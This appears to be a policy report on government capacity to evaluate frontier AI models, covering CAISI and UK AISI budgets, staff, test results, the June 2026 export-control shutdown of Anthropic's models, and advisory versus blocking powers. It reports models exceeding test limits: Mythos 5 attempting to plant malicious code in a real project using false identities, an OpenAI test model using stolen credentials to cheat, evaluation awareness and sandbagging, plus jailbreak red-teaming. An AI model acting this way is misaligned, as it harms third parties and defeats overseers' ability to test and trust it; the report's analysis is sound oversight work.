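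A standards body may be treated as part of the government even if the law that creates it says otherwise. When Congress created the accounting oversight board in 2002, the law said it was not a government agency, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes.

Thierer and Chilson's worry about capture is also harder to answer for an industry-funded standards body than for an ordinary agency. The largest developers would provide most of the funding and know the most about the tests. They could favour requirements that they already meet and a new rival does not. If competitors also agreed on when to release their products, they could violate antitrust law, so they might need Congress to protect the arrangement. Public supervision is supposed to prevent such abuses, so the supervisor must know enough to recognise a requirement that protects incumbents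 but does little for safety.

The government may need that knowledge quickly. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court said the Constitution probably doesn't allow a private body to put a firm out of business without a government agency reviewing the decision first. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a private body could recommend blocking a model, but federal officials would have to examine the evidence before the block took effect.

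## Do governments have the expertise to assess AI models?

All four positions depend on government expertise, though to different degrees, because officials must understand the evidence whether they review a decision to block a model, supervise an auditor or write a public warning. A licensing authority needs the most expertise because it must decide on every frontier model and be ready to defend each decision in court. An advisory body must test models just as well but can admit when it is unsure. Supervising private auditors takes fewer experts. The approach favored by opponents of a new agency needs the least central expertise, since it would leave most AI products to regulators such as the FDA. Some of these opponents also cite the government's lack of expertise as a reason not to give it more power.

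A government body that tests AI models needs skilled staff, salaries that can attract them, computers, access to the models, classified knowledge and sound methods. It can have plenty of one and still lack another.

### Budgets and staff

In November 2026 ABC News reported that UK AISI had about eight times CAISI's budget, while in July Transformer had put it at almost six times. Both are right, depending on how CAISI's funding is counted. UK AISI gets £66 million, or roughly $85 million, which is about eight times the $10 million Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026. But CAISI also has a $10 million loan, covering two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for upgrading government technology. IFP therefore puts CAISI's yearly funding at about $15 million, and UK AISI's budget is almost six times that.

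| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Computing | Cloud-based chips for its largest recent test | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with at least five American developers | Voluntary agreements with the major developers |
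| Published work | Since 2025, mostly assessments of Chinese models and guidance | About 40 blog posts in the first ten months of 2026 |

The gap will probably widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October. If the government spread that over three years, for example, the institute would have about £106 million a year, nearly 14 times CAISI's appropriation.

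IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of its total budget as Britain does. That figure is less useful, because testing a model takes about as much work in a large country as in a small one.

CAISI's budget also leaves out a good deal of federal expertise. The centre leads a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the group draws on its partner departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. These bodies employ far more scientists than UK AISI, though probably few of them work mainly on testing language models.

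### What a capable centre would cost

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations. A limited version would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations for the worst risks and write baseline standards, but would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. A fully equipped version would cost $84 million and could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to the centre.

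IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. This gives about $350,000 per technical employee. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million pays for about 28 people and no computing, or about 43 people with the loan. The equipped version would have $52 million for its main lines of work, enough for about 150 people. Nearly half of that money would go to developing evaluations and standards, and about a quarter to running the evaluations and following developments in AI. The other $32 million would pay for managers, support staff, contractors, overheads and computing.

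These numbers are rough. IFP applies one salary to everybody, which understates the cost of senior researchers and overstates the cost of administrators. It also assumes that an evaluation can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the engineers who built it can move on to other work. That looks optimistic, because UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks went from impossible for every model to mostly solvable in about a year. If a centre has to keep replacing its tests, it can't move the engineers who build them to other work, so $84 million may be too low.

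The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that its CAISI+ would need $67 million to $155 million a year and 80 to 150 technical staff, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. This overlaps with IFP's estimate, but the two are not really independent because both organizations used UK AISI for comparison. IFP's $84 million is almost exactly what UK AISI already gets.

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Existing work would get $11 million, and the other $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier models, more work on Chinese ones and assessments of AI progress. The total is close to the cost of IFP's limited version. Officials drew up the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

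Congress has been less generous. According to Transformer, the House Appropriations Committee had by July set a $20 million ceiling for CAISI, and a procedural rule kept the Science Committee from exceeding it in the bill to give CAISI a legal basis. That bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law. In November, more than five weeks into the new fiscal year, ABC News still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million.

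CAISI's shortage of money is partly a matter of priorities, because the Commerce Department could increase the centre's budget without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible. Moving 2% of the account to CAISI would more than double the centre's budget but leave less money for other NIST research.

### Pay and recruitment

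Federal pay may not fully explain the government's lack of AI experts, though people often blame it. An AI company can offer a senior researcher several times the top ordinary federal salary, but UK AISI does not pay much more than the American government does. A job advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, lists total pay of £65,000 to £145,000 depending on level, and the top figure is about $190,000.

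The British government pays UK AISI's specialists up to £145,000 by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. At the highest level, the base salary is £68,770 and the allowance is £76,230. The role also sits outside the usual pay framework for digital jobs. This lets UK AISI pay its specialists far above the normal civil service rate without raising everyone else's salary. The same salary will attract fewer American researchers, because they have more lucrative alternatives than most British ones. But UK AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

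CAISI has some flexibility in hiring and pay too. NIST can pay senior scientists on special scales above the ordinary cap, and it can hire some specialists through the excepted service, which avoids the normal competitive process. It can also borrow people temporarily from universities, non-profits or other agencies. IFP proposes adding a NIST Foundation, which could raise private money for fellowships and partnerships. That money could come from industry as well as charities, so unless Congress wrote strict rules, AI companies could end up paying for some of the people who test their models.

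A secure job with a clear purpose may matter as much as salary. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, citing Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But ABC News reported departures in November. By the end of July the centre had lost two directors, the second of whom resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In a team of about 40, one resignation can remove the only person who knows a particular kind of test.

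UK AISI has been more stable, but in July 2026 the British government decided to disband its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly.

Both bodies got much of their expertise from the companies they test. AISI lists a chief technology officer who led OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hiring them was probably the quickest way to build a competent institute, but it raises the same worry about conflicts of interest as the board of a private standards body does.

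### Computing, access and classified knowledge

For most tests, computing is a smaller problem than staffing. IFP puts it at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or less than $6 million a year even for the fully equipped CAISI. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated network, with a combined limit of a billion tokens. Using all of them would cost about $5,000 at an assumed average price of $5 per million. The cost rises when evaluators test several models in several configurations, or raise the limit to see whether a model can do more. It would still be small compared with the salaries of the people who built the network.

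Secure computing costs much more, and the most sensitive tests would combine a model's weights with secrets such as details of nuclear weapons design. The Federation of American Scientists cites an assessment by Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough to protect powerful models from a determined foreign state. Hiring a few more researchers would not solve this security problem.

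The quality of access varies a lot between tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an unusually open arrangement. From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor for misuse. The teams met about weekly, and OpenAI changed the safeguards as the testers found weaknesses.

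This is much better access than a week of sending prompts to a finished model, but testers need expertise to use it. Someone who has never studied an AI monitor will learn little from reading its reasoning, so a government with few experts may get less from the same access.

Governments have a clear advantage over companies and most private evaluators in classified knowledge. The NSA knows which attacks foreign spies use, and scientists at the Energy Department know which details would help someone build a nuclear weapon. A company can test whether its model gives a fluent answer about weapons design, but it may have nobody who is both able and legally allowed to say whether the answer is right. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and UK AISI's interim director was a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

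### What government testers have found

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The assessment is the best evidence of what CAISI can do, because budgets and job titles show only what a body might be able to do.

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Some of the results, next to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were:

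| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions, public | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics, public | 100% | 97% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges, from a university platform | 71% | 32% |

To combine such different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* a single ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

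P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and every additional 200 points of ability on CAISI's scale triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so on a question where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

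CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. A government that relied on the developer's report would have greatly underestimated the gap.

The reason for the difference is less certain. DeepSeek's model may have seen some of the public questions during training. The public tests in the table are also too easy to separate the best models, since no model can score much above 97%. Either way, CAISI's evaluation was useful because it used harder tests that DeepSeek had not chosen.

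A single ability score doesn't show how a model's abilities differ between fields, though. UK AISI looked only at hacking and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's figure covers five fields, and its hacking score for DeepSeek is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. The two results don't contradict each other, but an official deciding how long companies have to prepare for open models that can hack should use UK AISI's.

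CAISI's earlier work on DeepSeek is harder to separate from politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models answered 8%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates".

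The numbers are striking, and they could be accurate even if they are politically welcome. But CAISI also found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, lagged behind leading American ones, and most of its published assessments since 2025 have reached similar conclusions about Chinese models. We can't tell from these assessments whether the centre would be as frank in public about an American company.

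Companies have described some of what the testers find in private. OpenAI says CAISI found two security flaws that the company had missed in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. CAISI's experts at first thought the flaws were harmless, but then worked out how to combine them with another kind of attack. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

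UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, while the company was also arranging more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that deeper access helped government testers find a weakness serious enough for the company to restructure its safeguards.

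The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and they have an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. The testers also had help that ordinary attackers lack. Still, OpenAI changed its products in response to the testers' reports, which it probably would not have done if the reports had no value. So both governments have people who can find flaws that a leading developer has missed. The accounts do not include the number of flaws that the developers found and the governments missed.

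Government testers can also work fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later. Working this quickly, they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than for the other models.

Testing one model quickly is easier than consistently covering all of them. DSIT says UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and a minister said in March 2026 that the institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI also continues to test frontier models, but its coverage is hard to judge because it has halted publishing. Congress began asking about the halt in August, according to ABC News.

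The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that UK AISI's pre-release testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The institute had no power to stop Grok's release, so the complaint is only partly about expertise. Still, the institute's skill at measuring how much AI models help with cyber and biological attacks doesn't mean it can do much about sexualised images, a harm that affects far more people.

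### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's systems. Researchers had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent had gone beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs.

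In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding.

The incident is evidence about the institute's competence as well as the model's behaviour. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went on for three days before anyone noticed. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation while it ran, so staff learned of the activity only through a general security alarm. They had accepted the risk of open internet access with older models and, by the institute's own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its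 limits.

UK AISI did several things well. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the discovery, warned those affected, published an account and planned an outside review by METR. It is also adding live monitoring, tighter control of internet access and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

Private expertise did not prevent this kind of mistake. In the same month, a model in an OpenAI test reached Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, it used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get in, and was looking for secret information that would let it cheat. The model broke through the limits of the test, whereas UK AISI had given its agents internet access from the start.

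Knowing how to measure a dangerous ability is a separate skill from knowing how to contain it, and a larger CAISI would need both. A licensing authority that tested every frontier model with its safeguards off would risk a containment failure many times a year. It would have to pay for security engineers as well as evaluators, and its managers would have to be willing to delay tests until they were safe to run.

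### Limits of the science

More money would help with some problems. It would pay for repeated trials, so that results did not depend on only ten attempts. It would also pay experts to probe safeguards by hand and to read the long transcripts in which a model may have cheated, or may have failed because a question was badly written. With more money, CAISI could also test more models before their release.

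Other problems would remain even with an unlimited budget. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the best public models could succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. To find out how long a task takes a person, an evaluator has to pay people to do it, and timing ten experts on one 27-hour task takes 270 hours of skilled work. An evaluator with enough money can pay for those hours, but by the time the experts finish, the newest model may be able to do the task easily.

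METR is a private organisation, so this difficulty is not specific to government. Private auditors and the companies would face it too.

Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. UK AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this could in principle behave well for the examiners and badly afterwards, or deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

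It is also hard to judge real danger from a test score. If a model answers 80% of expert virology questions correctly, officials still don't know how much it would help a person with no laboratory experience. An uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people complete a harmless stand-in task, can reduce the uncertainty, but that task may leave out the hardest step of the dangerous one. Nobody has enough experience of AI-assisted attacks to check predictions of danger against real outcomes.

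These limits are most serious for a licensing authority, but they also weaken the case for private certificates. They are a poor argument for doing no testing, because government testers have repeatedly found specific flaws that companies then fixed, and fixing a flaw does not require a complete theory of AI risk.

### Lawmakers and the EU AI Office

Good testers are of limited use if the people they report to can't understand the results. IFP says briefings to American policymakers are infrequent, "high-level and sanitized", because too few experts have time to give them. Some questions go unanswered, such as whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

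Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some similar work. Legislators need someone they trust to tell them whether a $20 million testing centre can do the job they are giving it, but they don't need to know how to run an evaluation themselves.

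The EU's AI Office may have relatively few testers despite its large staff. When the European Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. That total isn't comparable with UK AISI's 100 or more technical employees. The office needs lawyers because it has to apply the EU's AI Act, which gives it legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack, including the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. But that power is of little use without staff who know what to look for in a model.

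### How to settle the question

Most of the existing evidence comes from governments and companies describing their own work. A blind comparison would be better. A government team, the developer and a private evaluator would each test the same unreleased model for the same length of time, then submit their findings to a neutral party before seeing anyone else's. Experts who did not know which team had written which report would then judge how serious each finding was.

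The overlap between the reports would be especially useful, because it gives a rough estimate of what everyone missed. Biologists count fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the developer finds *a* weaknesses, the government finds *b*, and *m* of them appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

If the developer finds 20 weaknesses, the government finds 12, and eight are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together the two teams have found 24, so about six remain. If only three are the same, the estimate rises to 80, and about 51 remain. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Both teams will probably find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Even a low estimate would be better than the present situation,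 where companies disclose some of what government testers found and nobody can say what share of the total it was.

In a second kind of trial, researchers could train a model to hide an ability or do badly on purpose, then see which teams noticed. UK AISI has already run a similar exercise, which compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. The organisers of such a trial know the right answer, which they never do with an ordinary frontier model. However, behaviour that was trained in deliberately may be easier or harder to detect than behaviour that arises by itself.

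Evaluators could also write down predictions before a release, such as how soon someone will break a model's safeguards or whether criminals will use it for a certain kind of attack, and publish the results a year later. This would test whether scores predict real harm, which the other two methods don't do. It would work much better for common harms than for rare disasters.

The results would help in choosing between the four positions. If CAISI's testers matched the developers on most risks, it would be harder to argue that the government knows too little to license models. If they did well only with help from a company's engineers, that would favour an adviser that companies will cooperate with. If private evaluators did better than both governments, the case for auditors would be stronger, though the government would still need enough experts to notice when an auditor's work got worse.

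## Does advice work without the power to block?

Skilled testers can only warn a company unless somebody has the power to act on what they find. Whether warnings are enough depends on how often companies ignore sound warnings and how much damage officials would do by enforcing mistaken ones. A recent American case provides some evidence on both points. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market without a licensing law or a new agency.

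### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

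On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called too. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

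The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security,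 and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the government's authority plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. An Anthropic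 customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

### What each side said

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. In public, the administration talked more about Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks said the company had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and a senior official complained to Fox Business of its "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

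Anthropic said the supposed jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, one of them Chinese, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

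The government still had some reason to worry. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic itself thought the version without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly, so an easy way around Fable's safeguards would have been serious. UK AISI had also made more progress than Amazon's report suggests. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, posted on the day of the release that his team had built a jailbreak within a few hours. After two more days, the team sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Davies claimed only "substantial progress" towards one, so both could be right. It is unclear whether American officials considered UK AISI's work.

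### What CAISI's tests contributed

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary applications for export licences. When a member asked whether his office had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

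That answer gives CAISI a larger role than Transformer's account, which attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the centre's tests seem to have had little influence. Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied measurements and other people decided what to do about them.

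Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's experts thought highly of the original safeguards, which had supposedly been too weak to leave in use. But CAISI has not published its findings, and even very strong safeguards could be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department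 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable in place.

He withdrew all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or promises had persuaded officials.

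### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer. On 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies.

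OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was cooperating because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release soon, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI launched the model publicly two days later. A White House official disputed that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

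Formally, OpenAI was following government advice when it accepted a delay of about two weeks. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his office had "tools" to limit the spread of their models. OpenAI's cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat a body that could only advise.

### A block without a standard

The government used an existing, though doubtful, power to stop a frontier model in about a day, without needing a new agency. Hoefer (2026) observes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that CAISI could already assess what models can do, but nobody had published a standard for which findings should lead to which restrictions.

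Hoefer describes two standards. Officials could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than other available tools, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the narrower standard, since other models could find the same flaws. The broader standard would cover nearly every frontier model, but a serious argument for it is that waiting for proof that an ability is new may mean acting too late. It is also easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do. In Fable's case, though, the comparison was simple. Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models, and CAISI could have done that before Lutnick sent his letter.

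Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. That result favors Anthropic, so its proposal deserves some suspicion, but the government could write its own scale. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical thresholds in an existing category of its export control list. That would use much the same powers as the June letter, but developers would know the rules in advance.

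A fair procedure would also tell a company what it is accused of and let it answer. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration how it would give notice, consider technical evidence, set deadlines and hear appeals. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable ability. The White House's testing framework might have answered some of these questions, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

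This episode is a poor guide to how a licensing law would work. Congress could require published criteria, evidence and a quick appeal, none of which Anthropic had. It could also give licensing decisions to people with no history of fighting the company. But a proper procedure takes time, and if the danger had been as grave as Sacks claimed, the speed of the June order would have been its main advantage.

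It is also unclear whether approval before release would have changed much. Officials reportedly knew about Fable's launch and did not object. A licensing authority might well have approved it on the evidence available on 8 June, then faced the same decision when Amazon called. Nobody knows whether the shutdown prevented an attack, but its harms are easier to see. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, and the five senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models they considered more dependable.

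### Bodies that only advise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence from an airline but cannot ground its planes. It has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. That rate is high, but it counts a small change to a manual the same as new equipment for a whole fleet.

Some recommendations take effect quickly. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the NTSB urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to close a nearby helicopter route whenever planes were using certain runways, and the FAA did so within days.

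The best-known failure concerns positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal. The NTSB began calling for it after a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969. Railways resisted because of the cost. In September 2008 a commuter train near Los Angeles ran through a red signal while its driver was texting, and 25 people died. Congress required the system the next month, but railways did not finish installing it until the end of 2020. The NTSB counted about 150 accidents that the system could have prevented, in which around 300 people died.

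A power to compel would have saved many of those people, but the rail regulator estimated that the system would cost roughly 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. The FAA has rejected another long-standing NTSB recommendation, to require a separate seat for children under two, because it expects that some families would drive rather than buy an extra ticket. Driving is more dangerous than flying, so if the FAA is right, following the NTSB's advice would have led to more deaths. An investigator who looks only at accidents can easily underestimate the harm that measures to prevent them would cause.

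The Chemical Safety Board does similar work for chemical accidents and has had less success. In 2006 it reported that combustible dust had caused 281 fires and explosions in American workplaces over 25 years, killing 119 people. It asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a national standard. Fourteen more workers died in a sugar refinery explosion in Georgia in 2008. OSHA started work on a rule the following year and dropped it in 2017.

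The Chemical Safety Board has done better when it could bypass a slow regulator. After a gas explosion killed six workers at a Connecticut power plant in 2010, the board urged an end to cleaning pipes by blowing natural gas through them. Connecticut banned the practice, and a private standards organisation wrote new safety rules.

Both boards depend on others to act on their advice. When the FAA agrees with the NTSB, it can order every airline to comply. OSHA has similar authority over employers but can take a decade to write a rule. CAISI and UK AISI mostly have to persuade the company itself. The company can change a safeguard much faster than a regulator can write a rule, but it may lose money by doing so.

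Companies have a good record of accepting advice to fix flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, fixed those that government testers found in their products. In December 2025 UK AISI reported that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse had risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute's advice was probably only one reason for the improvement, and the institute still broke every system it tested.

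There is much less evidence that a company would give up a launch because an adviser recommended it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, but that was its own decision. It released Fable even though UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. UK AISI leaves release decisions to developers, so Anthropic was not rejecting its advice, and it may have been right that its other defences were enough. But a company can act on a warning about a safeguard it can fix in a day much more easily than on a warning that it should not sell a product worth billions.

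### When a block is worth its mistakes

Whether a power to block is worth having depends partly on how accurate the test is. Suppose 1 frontier model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 16 of the 114 flagged models, or about 14%, would be dangerous.

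If officials block every flagged model, they prevent harm 16 times and make a costly mistake 98 times. Blocking is worthwhile only if the harm averted by a correct block is more than 98/16, or about six, times the cost of a wrongful one. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models the test catches and *f* the share of safe models it wrongly flags, blocking pays when

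harm averted ÷ cost of a wrongful block > f(1 − p) / (s × p)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Flagged models that are dangerous | Harm must exceed the cost of a wrongful block by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 14% | 6.1 |
| The test catches every dangerous model | 17% | 4.9 |
| The test wrongly flags 5% of safe models | 25% | 3.1 |
| A second, independent test of equal quality must confirm each flag | 57% | 0.8 |
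| 1 model in 10 is dangerous | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous | 0.8% | 125 |

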